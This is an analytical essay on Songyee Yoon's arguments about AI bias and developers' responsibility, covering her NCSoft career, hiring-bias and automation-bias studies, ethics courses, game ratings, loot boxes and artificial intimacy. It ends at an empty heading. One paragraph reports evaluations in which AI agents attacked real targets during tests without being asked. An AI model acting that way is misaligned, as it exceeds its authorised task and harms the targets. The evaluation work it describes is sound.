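# Yoon Song-yee on AI ethics and the responsibility of AI developers

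## Who Yoon Song-yee is and where she has spoken about AI

Yoon Song-yee (윤송이), who publishes in English as Songyee Yoon, is a South Korean technology executive and investor. She was president and chief strategy officer of NCSoft, a major South Korean online game company, and now runs Principal Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley fund for young AI companies. Since 2019 she has argued publicly that the people who build an AI system put their own views into it and must answer for those views and for the system's effects on society. She made this argument, called "developer responsibility" here, piecemeal in a column, speeches, recorded conversations, books and interviews. She made most of these statements while holding senior posts at NCSoft, which built AI into its own products.

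### Career

Yoon graduated from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical and computer models. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Songyee Yoon*, her thesis drew on research at the MIT Media Lab. She later became a vice president at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, where she led the development of personalised data services. According to the games-industry podcast Naavik, she joined NCSoft in 2008 and stayed for about fifteen years.

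Yoon's role in NCSoft's AI research is well documented, though some profiles exaggerate her role in the company itself. MIT EECS's *Songyee Yoon, Chief Strategy Officer and President of NCSOFT* credits her with helping to establish NCSoft, which is hard to reconcile with her arrival in 2008, since the company was founded in 1997. It also credits her with helping to found the company's AI Center and its Natural Language Processing Center, which worked on software that handles human language. NCSoft had set up its first AI research group in 2011, and the staff doubled from 150 in 2019 to 300 in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *For More Fun Games, 300 People Deployed for AI Research* (2023). The Asia Business Daily later reported that Lee Yeonsu, who led AI research at NCSoft for fourteen years, became chief executive of a separate company, NC AI, in February 2025. Yoon seems to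 have been a founder and sponsor of this research more than its day-to-day head.

Yoon held two other posts connected to the ethical side of NCSoft's business. She chaired the company's ESG (environmental, social and governance) committee, which was set up in March 2021, and the NC Cultural Foundation, its non-profit arm, which pays for university courses in AI ethics. Outside the company, Stanford HAI's *Songyee Yoon* lists her on the advisory council of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. She also sat on South Korea's Presidential Advisory Council for Science and Technology under two presidents and was a visiting fellow in the centre for racial equity policy at RAND, the American research organisation.

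Her husband, Kim Taek-jin, founded NCSoft and is its co-chief executive. Yoon has therefore never been an outside critic of the company, and she and her family belonged to the group she describes when she discusses developers' responsibilities to society.

NCSoft, which has since shortened its name to NC, made its reputation with online role-playing games in which many players share one world. KED Global's *NCSOFT taps ex-Pearl Abyss US head to lead N.America unit* (2024) lists Lineage, Aion, Blade & Soul and Guild Wars among them. Such games relied on AI well before chatbots became popular, because computer-controlled characters had to react to human players in real time. NCSoft also used AI to moderate players' chat and, in Lineage W, to translate it. Yoon told the news site Axios, in *Songyee Yoon* (2024), that ArenaNet, an NCSoft studio, had had a vice president of AI since 2005. She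 explained that games could adopt AI early because failure in a game does little harm. A fault can at worst crash the player's program, while a fault in a self-driving car can kill someone.

### When she left NCSoft

Yoon's departure from NCSoft took more than a year. The dates matter for reading her later remarks because a manager of AI products and an investor in AI companies have different interests. On 8 January 2024 she gave up the post of chief strategy officer in a reorganisation, as The Asia Business Daily's *NC reorganizes around CBO* reported. She remained head of NC West, an American subsidiary, and chair of the foundation. On 12 August 2024 the co-chief executive Park Byung-moo took over NC West. The newspaper's *NC Executes Sudden Leadership Changes in Overseas Subsidiaries* still called her "President" and said she was expected to concentrate on the foundation. She resigned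 from the foundation in the spring of 2025, and the newspaper's *Yoon Song-i, Former NCSoft President, Steps Down as Chairperson* (2025) called her the former president.

Other accounts do not quite match this sequence. Axios introduced her as president and chief strategic officer on 25 January 2024, more than two weeks after she had given up the strategy post. In April, Axios' *Gaming finds new role as AI's open ethics lab* (2024) still described her as a top gaming industry executive. GamesBeat's *NCSoft’s Songyee Yoon believes in gaming for a better world* (2024) called her president of NCSoft around the time of its summit that May. The Milken Institute's *Songyee Yoon*, a speaker's page for a conference the same month, lists her as both president of NCSoft and founder of her fund.

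In a 2026 interview with the games-industry site GamesBeat, *How humans reason different from AI and why that’s an investment opportunity*, Yoon said she had left NCSoft "about three years ago". That would mean 2023, which the reports from 2024 rule out. The best date for the end of her management role is August 2024. She also said she had been in her new position for about two and a half years, which agrees with the overlap on the Milken Institute's page, so the "three years" looks like a loose recollection.

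The fund is called Principal Venture Partners, though The Asia Business Daily and the Korean newspaper Financial News both spell it "Principle". Such mistakes are common in the English coverage. Korean outlets spell her given name Song-yi or Song-i, and a machine-translated article from 2021 refers to her as "he". At least two American publications describe her as chief executive of NCSoft, a post she never held.

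### Her statements on AI, 2019–2026

Her main public statements on AI and responsibility are these:

- November 2019: the column "Ethics in the AI Era", on NCSoft's blog. The date comes from Kang, in *NC Leading ESG Management in the Gaming Industry, Focusing on 'AI Ethics'*, a news report of June 2021.
- December 2019 (date of publication): a speech at a Korea–Sweden business summit.
- 11–13 January 2020: remarks at a roundtable that the Aspen Institute, an American policy forum, held in Santa Barbara on artificial intimacy, meaning emotional closeness between a person and a machine designed to simulate feeling. Gloria (2020), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes Yoon's warning that companies or political parties could exploit human empathy.
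- April 2021 to spring 2022: AI Framework, a series of conversations with five scholars from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, which NCSoft released on YouTube and its blog. The company's written principles have a confusingly similar name, the NC AI Ethics Framework.
- November 2022: *The Most Human Future*, a Korean-language book made from those conversations. Some English sources translate the title as *The Most Humane Future*.
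- Late 2022: a speech on AI ethics at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, which Lee (2022), in *NCSoft leads AI-powered ethical management*, quotes.
- 22 June 2023: an interview with the Korean daily Hankyoreh about prejudice in AI and beyond it, which appears in Korea University's *Media coverage*.
- January 2024: the Axios interview, recorded at the World Economic Forum in Davos, on why developers need what she called a responsible mindset.
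- Spring 2024: *Push Play*, a book about games and play. It includes the argument that when one group of people sets a game's rules, that group imposes its worldview on everyone else.
- 2024: *Mosaic of Minds*, a book in English on how AI and humanity can coexist.
- 2026: the GamesBeat interview, in which she said that governance should deal with the people who own and use AI.
- 2 September 2026: an interview with Financial News, *In the AI Era, Falling Intelligence Costs Mean Corporate Competitiveness Depends on* (2026), mostly about business. She added that however many options AI offers, someone must choose among them and take responsibility for the outcome.

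*Mosaic of Minds* is almost certainly an English edition of the 2022 book, although neither Yoon nor her publishers say so outright. Yoon announced on her website that an English version of the Korean book would come out in spring 2024, and *Mosaic of Minds* came out that year. The contents also match. Choi's *Yoon Song-i, NCSoft CSO, Publishes 'The Most Human Future' Featuring AI Vision* describes the Korean book as a compilation of talks with scholars from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, and the speakers' agency Stern Strategy Group says *Mosaic of Minds* features educators from the same three universities.

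The strongest evidence that the two books overlap is in the endorsements that Simon & Schuster prints for Yoon's *Mosaic of Minds*. They come from Korean engineers, professors and media figures, and the latest year any of them mentions is 2021. One endorser, the television director Kim Jong-Woo, discusses Yoon's choice of "humane" and "future" for the title, but neither word is in the English title. However, Yoon's website lists the two books as separate works, and Simon & Schuster's blurb mentions conversations with people in business and policy as well as academics, so the English text may contain additions. Still, it would be a mistake to count the two books as independent statements of her view.

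### What kind of record this is

Yoon has made her case on AI ethics in remarks of a few sentences, mostly answers to other people's questions, and has not written a systematic treatise. Readers have to piece the whole argument together. The Aspen report contains three quotations from her, which a rapporteur selected from a two-day meeting. At Davos she also talked about television adaptations, shutting down unpopular games, and the first computer games she played as a child. The GamesBeat conversation is mainly about investing, and she discusses AI governance in only one answer.

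AI Framework and the book that came out of it are longer, but Yoon led the discussion in them and the scholars supplied much of the argument. Kang's article on the series quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the political scientist Rob Reich, both of Stanford, but not Yoon. Readers could easily credit her with her guests' positions. Choi quotes the book's prologue, in which Yoon hopes for more discussion and for social consensus on important values. That modest aim suits a book of conversations better than it would a theory of responsibility.

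Much of the Korean coverage also began as company publicity. Choi's article reports an NCSoft announcement and includes the company's count of 1.7 million views for the series, and Kang relies on NCSoft's account of its own ESG work. Reports like these are good evidence for dates, titles and what the company wanted people to know, but weak evidence that anything changed inside NCSoft, because the reporters included no critics' views.

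Her subject has shifted since she became an investor. Of the thirteen 2026 engagements listed on her website, ten concern investment, startups or the AI industry. The other three are a January evening in Washington that included ethical innovation among its topics, a session on democracy and AI that she moderated at MIT in May, and a panel on skills and ethics in Seoul the same month. Most of her argument about developers is therefore in her statements from 2019 to early 2024, and the 2026 interviews show how her emphasis has changed since then.

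### Algorithmic bias and machine bias

Algorithmic bias, one of two kinds of bias that come up throughout these statements, means systematic, repeatable errors in an AI system's results that come from its data or programming. Unlike a random mistake, which can affect anyone, these errors go in the same direction for the same kind of person. In *기업윤리 브리프스* (2019), a business-ethics brief from South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, the technology consultant Han Sang-ki cited the notorious case of Google's image-recognition software identifying a Black woman as a gorilla. Han attributed this and similar failures to imperfect algorithms, too little data or faulty training.

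Yoon uses "machine bias" to mean people's tendency to think a result is fair or correct because a computer produced it. At Davos she described it as the belief that "because it's what the algorithm says, it must be right". For example, if a game's chat filter flags a player for abuse, an employee shows machine bias by confirming the ban without reading the messages because they assume there was a good reason for the flag, even if the filter happened to be right. The term is unfortunate, since many writers use "machine bias" for prejudice in the system itself, and psychologists usually call the human tendency "automation bias".

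Yoon had already raised the idea in 2020 at the Aspen roundtable, where Gloria recorded her saying that people take a computer's result to be "more accurate, more just, more moral". The two biases make each other worse. A skewed result does more damage when people have stopped checking, and they are less likely to discover that it is skewed. Better data can reduce algorithmic bias but not misplaced trust, which it may even increase. Yoon therefore told Axios that consumers and users, not only developers, should expect some bias in any AI system.

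## How developers' choices enter AI systems, and who is responsible

Yoon's case for developer responsibility starts from how people build software and ends with a claim about who must answer for it. Her 2019 speech, her 2024 interviews and *Push Play* supply the steps:

1. Developers make choices. They decide which data a system learns from, which rules it follows and, in a game, which characters players meet.
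2. Their views shape those choices. Yoon told Axios at Davos that software "really reflects the perspective of those who are developing this". She thought this truer still of AI, because people decide at many points what goes into the training data.
3. Users take the result as neutral, the habit she calls machine bias.
4. With enough repetition, one group's view becomes normal. Once developers have coded their values into a game or an AI model, she told Axios that spring, those values can become "the de facto view of our society".
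5. Developers are therefore responsible for the views in their systems and for the effects.

Researchers can test the first four claims. The last is a moral claim, and it needs the further premise that people are responsible for effects they helped cause and could have foreseen. Yoon takes this premise for granted.

In the Korean version of her 2019 speech, Yoon said that AI by its nature cannot escape bias, because systematic errors can enter at any stage from data collection to programming. If that is true, developers can have a duty to look for bias, reduce it where possible and tell users about the rest, but not a duty to build an unbiased system, since nobody can.

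### The female heroes

Yoon traces her interest in the subject to an argument at work. She told Axios that many years ago she noticed that most heroes in games were male. She asked the developers for more female heroes, since more women were playing and she thought of heroes as role models. The developers pushed back strongly, asking why it would be better to have similar numbers of men and women.

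She had no good answer. She had assumed that fair representation was good without asking why, so she took the question to philosophy professors. Conversations like these later filled *The Most Human Future*.

The story fits the first steps of her argument. Someone had decided each time that the hero should be a man, and the pattern looked natural until Yoon asked about it. A player who spends ten years in such a world sees the pattern every day. In *Push Play*, she also complained that the women in games often had impossible bodies and carried huge weapons.

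But the developers' question was fair, and it applies to Yoon too. Her preference for equal numbers is also a view, and if the developers had agreed, it would have replaced theirs in the game. Since developers can't keep views out, responsibility is closer to being able to give reasons for the views that go in. By her own account, Yoon could not yet do this.

According to Axios, Yoon's *Push Play* cites a study in which transgender and gender-nonconforming players reported more self-worth and confidence when their avatars matched their gender expression. This is some evidence that characters matter to the people who play them, though it can't show how many heroes should be women.

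AI developers may make more decisions than game artists, as Yoon says, but they often can't predict what each decision will do, which weakens the comparison between games and AI. An artist who draws a male hero knows that the hero is male, but nobody at an AI company decides as directly that a program should prefer a man's job application to a woman's.

### Bias in current models

Recent tests of AI in hiring show that a system can behave very differently from how its makers probably wanted. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They used about 6,000 real American job advertisements and wrote pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to a phone interview,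 for 24,024 pairs in all.

The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. It also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of these newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

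*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a similar test in a Japanese setting. Four of the five models gave significantly higher scores to applicants with female names than to otherwise identical applicants with male names. The fifth also scored applicants with female names higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large amount of text. This is an inference, because they did not compare the same model before and after that stage, and they used only one model to represent all models from before 2024. If they are right, the finding supports Yoon's claim that developers' decisions matter and shows that the raw data does not determine the outcome.

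An AI hiring manager that prefers women by almost six points fits less well with Yoon's idea that a system reflects its makers' perspective. It is unlikely that any company wanted that preference. More likely, developers tried to remove one bias and introduced another. Yoon's argument therefore works better as a claim about developers' actions than about their beliefs.

### Who is missing from the data

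Yoon argues that AI training data leaves out people who are not online. At Davos she said that only 65 percent of the world's population had access to broadband. Even if a company trains its AI on all the data on the internet, the system does not represent people without a connection, because they write little of that data.

More people are online now. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, leaving 2 billion offline (ITU 2026). This percentage is not directly comparable with Yoon's, because the agency counts internet users and Yoon spoke of access to broadband.

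The people offline also differ from the people online. In high-income countries 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Use is higher in cities (82 percent) than in the countryside (63 percent), and higher among men (79 percent) than among women (74 percent). The absence of the 2 billion people offline skews the data because they are disproportionately poor and rural. A model trained on the internet will tend to contain less information about lives like theirs, which is how missing data becomes algorithmic bias.

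Even 76 percent probably overstates the share of people whose writing is in the data. Many people read online but rarely write, and much of the older text comes from years when fewer people had internet access.

Yet the argument has less bearing on developers' responsibility than it first seems to. AI engineers did not create the gap in internet access, and they can't collect text that nobody wrote. But they control what they claim about their systems, and they can pay for material from groups that the internet leaves out. Yoon presented the gap mainly as a limitation that everyone should know about.

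### Whether people absorb bias from AI

A bias in an AI system can become a society's view only if people absorb it. Axios's article on *Push Play* added that studies had found people absorb biases from AI, but it didn't name the studies. The most likely source is a set of experiments by two psychologists in Spain, which Scientific American had described in almost the same words in *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*.

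In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease. Each volunteer looked at images of dark and light dots, which stood for cells in a tissue sample, and judged which colour was more common. Some also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", that they believed came from an AI system. The label was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

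In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people without the AI misjudged 6 percent of the ten tricky images, while people with it misjudged 35 percent. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed everyone new images. Those who had used it still misjudged 18 percent of the tricky ones, compared with 5 percent for the others. In a third experiment, about 80 percent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway.

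These results only partly support Yoon's worry. The volunteers were not doctors, and the dermatologist Joseph Kvedar told Scientific American that the study has very limited implications for physicians and the AI tools they use. The error concerned coloured dots, which nobody has prejudices about. The unaided round came straight after the aided one, so the experiments can't show whether the habit lasts for months. No one received the same bad advice from a person, so it is unclear whether people trusted the labels because a computer had produced them.

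In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked fifty people to judge whether the average face in groups of twelve was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65 percent of the time. When new volunteers worked alongside the program, their rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50 percent to 61 percent by the last round.

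Other volunteers saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person. Their bias grew too, but by less. So at least some of the effect came from the belief that the answers came from a machine, which is close to what Yoon means by machine bias.

### Whether a more diverse team would help

In *Push Play*, Yoon objects to a single group setting the rules for everyone. The obvious remedy is a more mixed team, which is reasonable for the rules and characters of a game. A team with more women might have asked about the missing heroines sooner.

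Skewed data is a different problem. In the experiment with the faces, the program picked up a small lean in other people's answers and exaggerated it, though no programmer had put a view about sad faces into the system. Glickman and Sharot traced the exaggeration to inconsistency in the answers. When they gave the program accurate answers with a 3 percent lean, it reproduced the 3 percent. When they gave it random answers with the same lean, it called every group of faces sad. With accurate answers and no lean, it was right 96 percent of the time and almost free of bias.

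A team of any make-up would have got these results from the same data and the same program. Better data helped, together with a known right answer to check the program against. A diverse team may be quicker to suspect a problem and ask for such a check, but it still has to run the check. Questions like how many heroes should be female have no correct answer to check against, so the mix of people on the team matters more for them.

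### Who should answer for a biased system

Suppose an employer's screening software rejects too many older applicants. An engineer chose the training method, and a manager released the product without testing it for age bias. A supplier had sold them records of past hiring, and the employer decided to reject everyone below a certain score. The engineer helped cause the result, but may not have known what was in the records and could not have stopped the release.

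Causing part of a harm is therefore not enough to make one engineer responsible for all of it. Responsibility also depends on what each person knew and could have changed. Engineers should be able to explain why they chose a method, and should speak up when they see a problem. The company has more responsibility because it can order tests, delay a release or refuse a sale. It can also face legal claims. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the algorithms discriminated.

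Power inside a company depends on more than rank. Yoon was a senior executive when she asked for more female heroes, and the developers still resisted her.

Yoon has never said that developers alone are responsible, and her statements are a good reply to the objection that she blames engineers for what many people decide. In the Korean text of her 2019 speech, she refers to a growing responsibility in both developing and using AI. At Davos, she warned consumers and also said that "not just the gaming company" but everyone who contributes to these worlds should have a responsible mindset. On this view, the employer who sets the cut-off score also has duties, but they don't reduce the engineer's.

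Yoon does not say how to divide the responsibility, and if everyone shares it, each party can blame another. There is also evidence that users can't take on much of it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their dot experiment with a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the last and largest of three experiments, with 243 people, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misjudged 32 percent of the images on which the AI was wrong, compared with 35 percent for unwarned participants and 4 percent for people working without AI. The warning did help once the AI was off, when the warned group's error rate fell to 15 percent and the unwarned group's to 24 percent.

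An earlier experiment in the series found a stronger effect, so warnings are worth giving. But telling users to be alert, as Yoon does, leaves most of the problem unsolved. Vicente and Matute add that too much faith in human oversight can let developers, companies and government agencies escape accountability. It makes more sense to put the heaviest duty on those who can find and correct an error before anyone uses the system, usually the company that develops it.

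### Her position in 2026

By 2026 Yoon was emphasizing the people who own and use AI more. Asked in a GamesBeat interview about players' resistance to AI in games, she objected to the vocabulary. She said the name "AI" makes people think of the technology as human, and "AI safety" sounds "as if AI were something inherently dangerous". "It's an algorithm," she said. "It's the humans who use it." She wanted to know who owns the technology and which checks and balances should apply to the people using it.

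That September, Financial News asked her what would become scarce once AI had made intelligence plentiful. She named judgment and trust, then discussed the responsibility of whoever chooses among AI's answers. She did not say whether a person or the company as a whole should make that choice.

These remarks are slightly at odds with what she had said before. At Davos she recalled people who used to ask her why anyone should worry about ethics when AI was only a technology. In 2026 she herself said "it's just technology", though she wanted to put the ethical questions to human beings, not drop them as the doubters had. Even so, the phrase plays down her earlier insight that a system already contains its makers' choices before anyone uses it, so even a careful employer will get skewed advice from a skewed hiring model.

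She seems to have extended her view more than revised it. She has held throughout that people must answer for what AI does, and her view in 2019 already included users. She told GamesBeat that policymakers should consider data integrity and training, among other topics, and these are largely developers' work. The owner of an AI system is also often the company that built it. Her emphasis has changed, and so has her role. She now invests in AI companies, which gives her an interest in people seeing AI as ordinary technology, although rules for owners would also apply to the companies she funds.

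Events in 2026 make Yoon's objection to the term "AI safety" harder to accept. Reports by the evaluation group METR in August and the UK AI Security Institute in October described AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacking real targets during tests without being asked to. Yoon could reply that humans are still responsible because they built the agents, gave them tools and set them running. That is true, but those humans are mainly developers and testers, since no user had misused the agents. To prevent more such attacks, they have to study how the system itself behaves, which is a large part of what "AI safety" means.

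## Her remedies: ethics teaching, public discussion and industry self-regulation

Yoon has proposed several ways to help developers meet the responsibility she assigns them, though never as a single programme. She wants universities to teach ethics to programmers, the public to discuss which values matter, and the industry to write its own rules. She has also suggested limits on what AI products should do to their users.

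### Teaching ethics to programmers

Yoon wants future developers to think about ethics before they start work. The Korea Times (2022) quoted her saying that the industry must "change how young people in the industry should be nurtured". The political scientist Rob Reich had made a similar point to her in the AI Framework series. Kang reported him saying that students should consider bias and fairness as soon as they learn the basics of algorithms, and that it was no longer acceptable to send those who cared about ethics to the philosophy department. He predicted that ethics would become a core course in computer engineering.

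The NC Cultural Foundation began funding the development of AI ethics courses at Stanford and MIT in 2020 and at Harvard in 2021. Lee wrote in *NCSoft, the Core of ESG Management is 'AI Ethics'* that the results would be free to use worldwide.

The Harvard money went to Embedded EthiCS, a programme Harvard had started in 2017 to teach ethics inside computer science courses. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) explained in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot it when they had a technical problem to solve. A separate ethics course does little to prevent this. The founders wanted students to practise ethical reasoning until it became a habit.

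A philosopher, usually an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow, works with the professor of a computing course to find an ethical problem in that week's material. The philosopher then teaches one or two classes on it and sets an assignment. Students learn to spot ethical problems, reason about them and defend their answers. The pilot ran for three semesters in fourteen courses, on subjects from data systems to robotics.

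In the machine learning course, students discussed an employer whose hiring practices had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with race. They also studied a mathematical proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that some sensible standards of fairness conflict. Suppose a program screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in the first group and 32 in the second would do the job well. The program recommends 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second. In both groups, 80 percent of the people it recommends would do well, and so would 20 percent of those it rejects, so a recommendation or rejection means the same in both groups. But the program misses 20 percent of the good applicants in the first group (10 of 50) and 50 percent in the second (16 of 32). It also recommends 20 percent of the weak applicants in the first group but only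 6 percent in the second. No program can equalise all of these figures unless it predicts perfectly or the groups contain the same share of good applicants.

A programmer therefore has to choose a standard and justify it. For their assignment, the students designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices. When Yoon's developers asked her why a game should have as many heroines as heroes, she could not similarly defend the idea.

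### Whether the teaching works

In every course in the Harvard pilot, more than 80 percent of survey respondents found the sessions interesting. But students can find a session interesting without learning much from it, and Grosz and colleagues had no comparison group.

Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto did use a comparison group when they evaluated a similar programme in 2022. Somerset gives the figures in *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. The researchers surveyed 217 students who took an ethics module and 624 who did not about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly before the module. Afterwards, the students who took it averaged 32.39 points and the others 28.21, a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

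These are still students' opinions of themselves, and a programmer can feel confident about ethics but miss an ethical problem in their own work. Horton later said that former students were better at identifying ethical issues in their jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*. That is closer to what Yoon needs, although Horton helps run the programme.

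More ethics teaching may not add much. In a 2023 study of students who had taken ethics modules in several courses, listed in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, Horton and colleagues concluded that a modest number of modules over a whole degree may be enough. That would help universities with few philosophers available to teach. The core course Reich predicts goes beyond what this evidence suggests is necessary.

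According to Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025), demand for the modules at Harvard exceeds what the programme can supply, and it has helped universities including Stanford and Toronto to start their own. But Huzeyfe Demirtas, who teaches in the programme, still hears some students say "I'm just building a robot here". A student interviewed in The Harvard Crimson's *What’s Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* in 2023 doubted that people at Harvard took the programme seriously.

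The greater difficulty comes after graduation. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's large introductory course, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates may not feel able to question what a manager asks them to do. He hopes that thinking about such situations early will help, and it may, but a junior engineer doesn't have the authority to stop a product's release, even with an excellent argument against it.

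### Public discussion

Yoon's second remedy is public discussion, because experts can't settle every question about values. The AI Framework conversations and the resulting book dealt with how people and AI should live together. Kang names only two of Yoon's five guests, Reich and Fei-Fei Li. Li created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern boom in AI. She told Yoon that AI needed the perspectives of ethics, education and philosophy as well as engineers' methods.

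Choi reported that NCSoft planned to send copies of *The Most Human Future* to universities and to high schools that specialise in AI, and that Yoon's royalties would pay for research on ethics teaching. The plan would get the book to people who will build AI, but it would do less for people who will only be affected by it.

The foundation that Yoon chaired was funding programmes at all three of the scholars' universities. This doesn't mean that any of the five tailored their remarks to please a sponsor, and Reich and Li had established reputations long before NCSoft approached them. But NCSoft chose the guests and the host and published the result, and when Reich called for ethics teaching, he was endorsing the kind of work that the foundation funded.

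It is also hard to see how conversations like these would produce the agreement on values that Yoon hoped for. Viewers could watch professors talk, but the project gave them no way to deliberate with one another or decide anything. People who disagree about how many heroes should be women may understand each other better after a good discussion and still disagree. A game company then has to choose, and Yoon has not said how it should do so without consensus.

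### Game ratings as a model for AI

In her 2019 speech at the Korea–Sweden business summit, Yoon proposed that the games industry lead in writing rules for consumer AI because it had experience regulating itself. In the early 1990s, American consumer groups and members of Congress objected to violence in games, and in 1994 Congress considered a bill to impose ratings. The industry responded by founding the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates games by age and content. Congress accepted the arrangement. Yoon concluded that companies can protect customers without a government regulator if they enforce their own rules and have reasons to obey them.

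Her best evidence is a 2009 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which she cited only in the Korean version. She described it accurately. The commission sent teenagers into shops to try to buy entertainment meant for adults, and shops refused 80 percent of their attempts to buy games rated for mature players. Shops refused much less often when the teenagers tried to buy films on DVD or music, and the commission judged that the games industry outperformed both of those industries.

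She was less careful elsewhere. She gave 2005 as the year the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. California passed the law that year, and the Court struck it down in June 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The right date would have helped her argument, because Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion cited the commission's findings as a sign the voluntary system was working. She also said that no company distributes a game without an ESRB rating. Console makers require ratings, but Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, sells many games that have none.

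Yoon's more serious mistake was to list Korea's Game Rating Board, alongside the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, as an example of self-regulation. The industry set up the ESRB and PEGI, but the Korean state created the Game Rating Board in 2006 as a public body, and the committee that replaced it is also public. Since 2014, that committee has delegated the rating of games below the adult category to a private board. Korea is therefore an example of a government sharing its work with industry. Even in America, the industry set up the ESRB because Congress was threatening to act.

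Ratings also suit violence better than they suit AI. Anyone who plays a violent game can see the violence, and it usually doesn't change from day to day. Bias in a hiring model isn't visible in this way, and Gao and colleagues needed thousands of paired applications to measure the preferences of the models they tested. A developer can also change a model's behaviour overnight.

Game raters have faced both problems. In 2005 the ESRB had to change its rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* after players found a sex scene hidden in the game's files. For years it also warned buyers of online games that the experience might change during play, because it could not rate what players would say to each other. An AI character that makes up its own lines creates the same problem within the game itself. Companies could still agree on rules for AI, but they would have to keep testing systems after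 release, and outsiders would need enough access to check the results.

### Loot boxes

Korea's experience with loot boxes is a better guide to how companies behave when customers can't check on them. A loot box is a random reward that a player pays for before learning whether it is a rare sword or something nearly worthless. The company sets the odds on its own computers, and no single player can open enough boxes to check them.

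Korean game companies began publishing reward odds under a voluntary code in 2015. In early 2021, players of Nexon's *MapleStory* protested over hidden odds, and Nexon's disclosures showed that some of the most desirable combinations of rewards could never appear. Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon 11.6 billion won in January 2024 for lowering odds without telling players. A law requiring companies to publish odds took effect that March.

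The fine was against Nexon, but NCSoft's mobile game Lineage M earned a great deal from loot boxes. In October 2018 Yoon's husband, Kim Taek-jin, defended them before the National Assembly as a technical device for distributing items fairly. In 2021 the industry's association, to which NCSoft belonged, opposed compulsory disclosure, arguing that the odds were trade secrets.

In her speech, about a year after her husband's testimony, Yoon discussed violence at length but did not mention loot boxes. Loot boxes fail her own conditions for self-regulation, since a company that profits from hidden odds has little incentive to police them. AI resembles loot boxes more than violence in this respect, because the developer knows far more than the customer and the harmful version of a product may be the more profitable one. Game makers have useful experience to offer AI companies, but it includes a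 voluntary system that the government had to replace.

### Artificial intimacy

At the Aspen Institute's roundtable in January 2020, shortly after NCSoft published the speech, Yoon asked for protection against companies like her own. She described machines with "immense cognitive empathy" that do not necessarily share the moral standards people expect of one another. Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise what someone else feels. A program that recognises a user's loneliness will use it to sell them something if its owner has designed it to, which a decent person would not do to a friend.

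Gloria quotes her as saying that "we probably need work on developing policy guidelines" against attempts to exploit people's empathy in this way. She did not say what the guidelines should forbid, or whether companies or governments should write them. If she meant governments, she was already asking for more than self-regulation.

Other people at the meeting made the detailed proposals. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute suggested that a machine should tell users it doesn't really understand them. Richard Whitt, a former policy director at Google, wanted to borrow from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests before their own. Khan (2020), in *Human-Machine Relations*, recalls a consensus that AI should supplement human relationships and not replace them, but this was the group's conclusion and not specifically Yoon's.

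Whitt's idea addresses Yoon's worry better than Chui's does. The MIT professor Sherry Turkle told the group about an older woman, whose child had recently died, who talked to a robot seal called PARO. The seal did very little, but the woman decided that it was sad for her and began to comfort it. A notice about what the robot understands might not have changed how she felt, just as warnings had little effect on Vicente and Matute's volunteers while the AI was advising them. A duty of loyalty would instead limit how the seal's owner could use her attachment.

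Game companies will face this question as their characters become better at conversation. Asia Economy's *"AI May Control Gamers"* reported in 2024 that Nexon had set up an AI ethics committee of volunteers from different departments. The committee can set guidelines for Nexon, but they don't bind a competitor that makes its characters as hard to leave as possible.

### Friction

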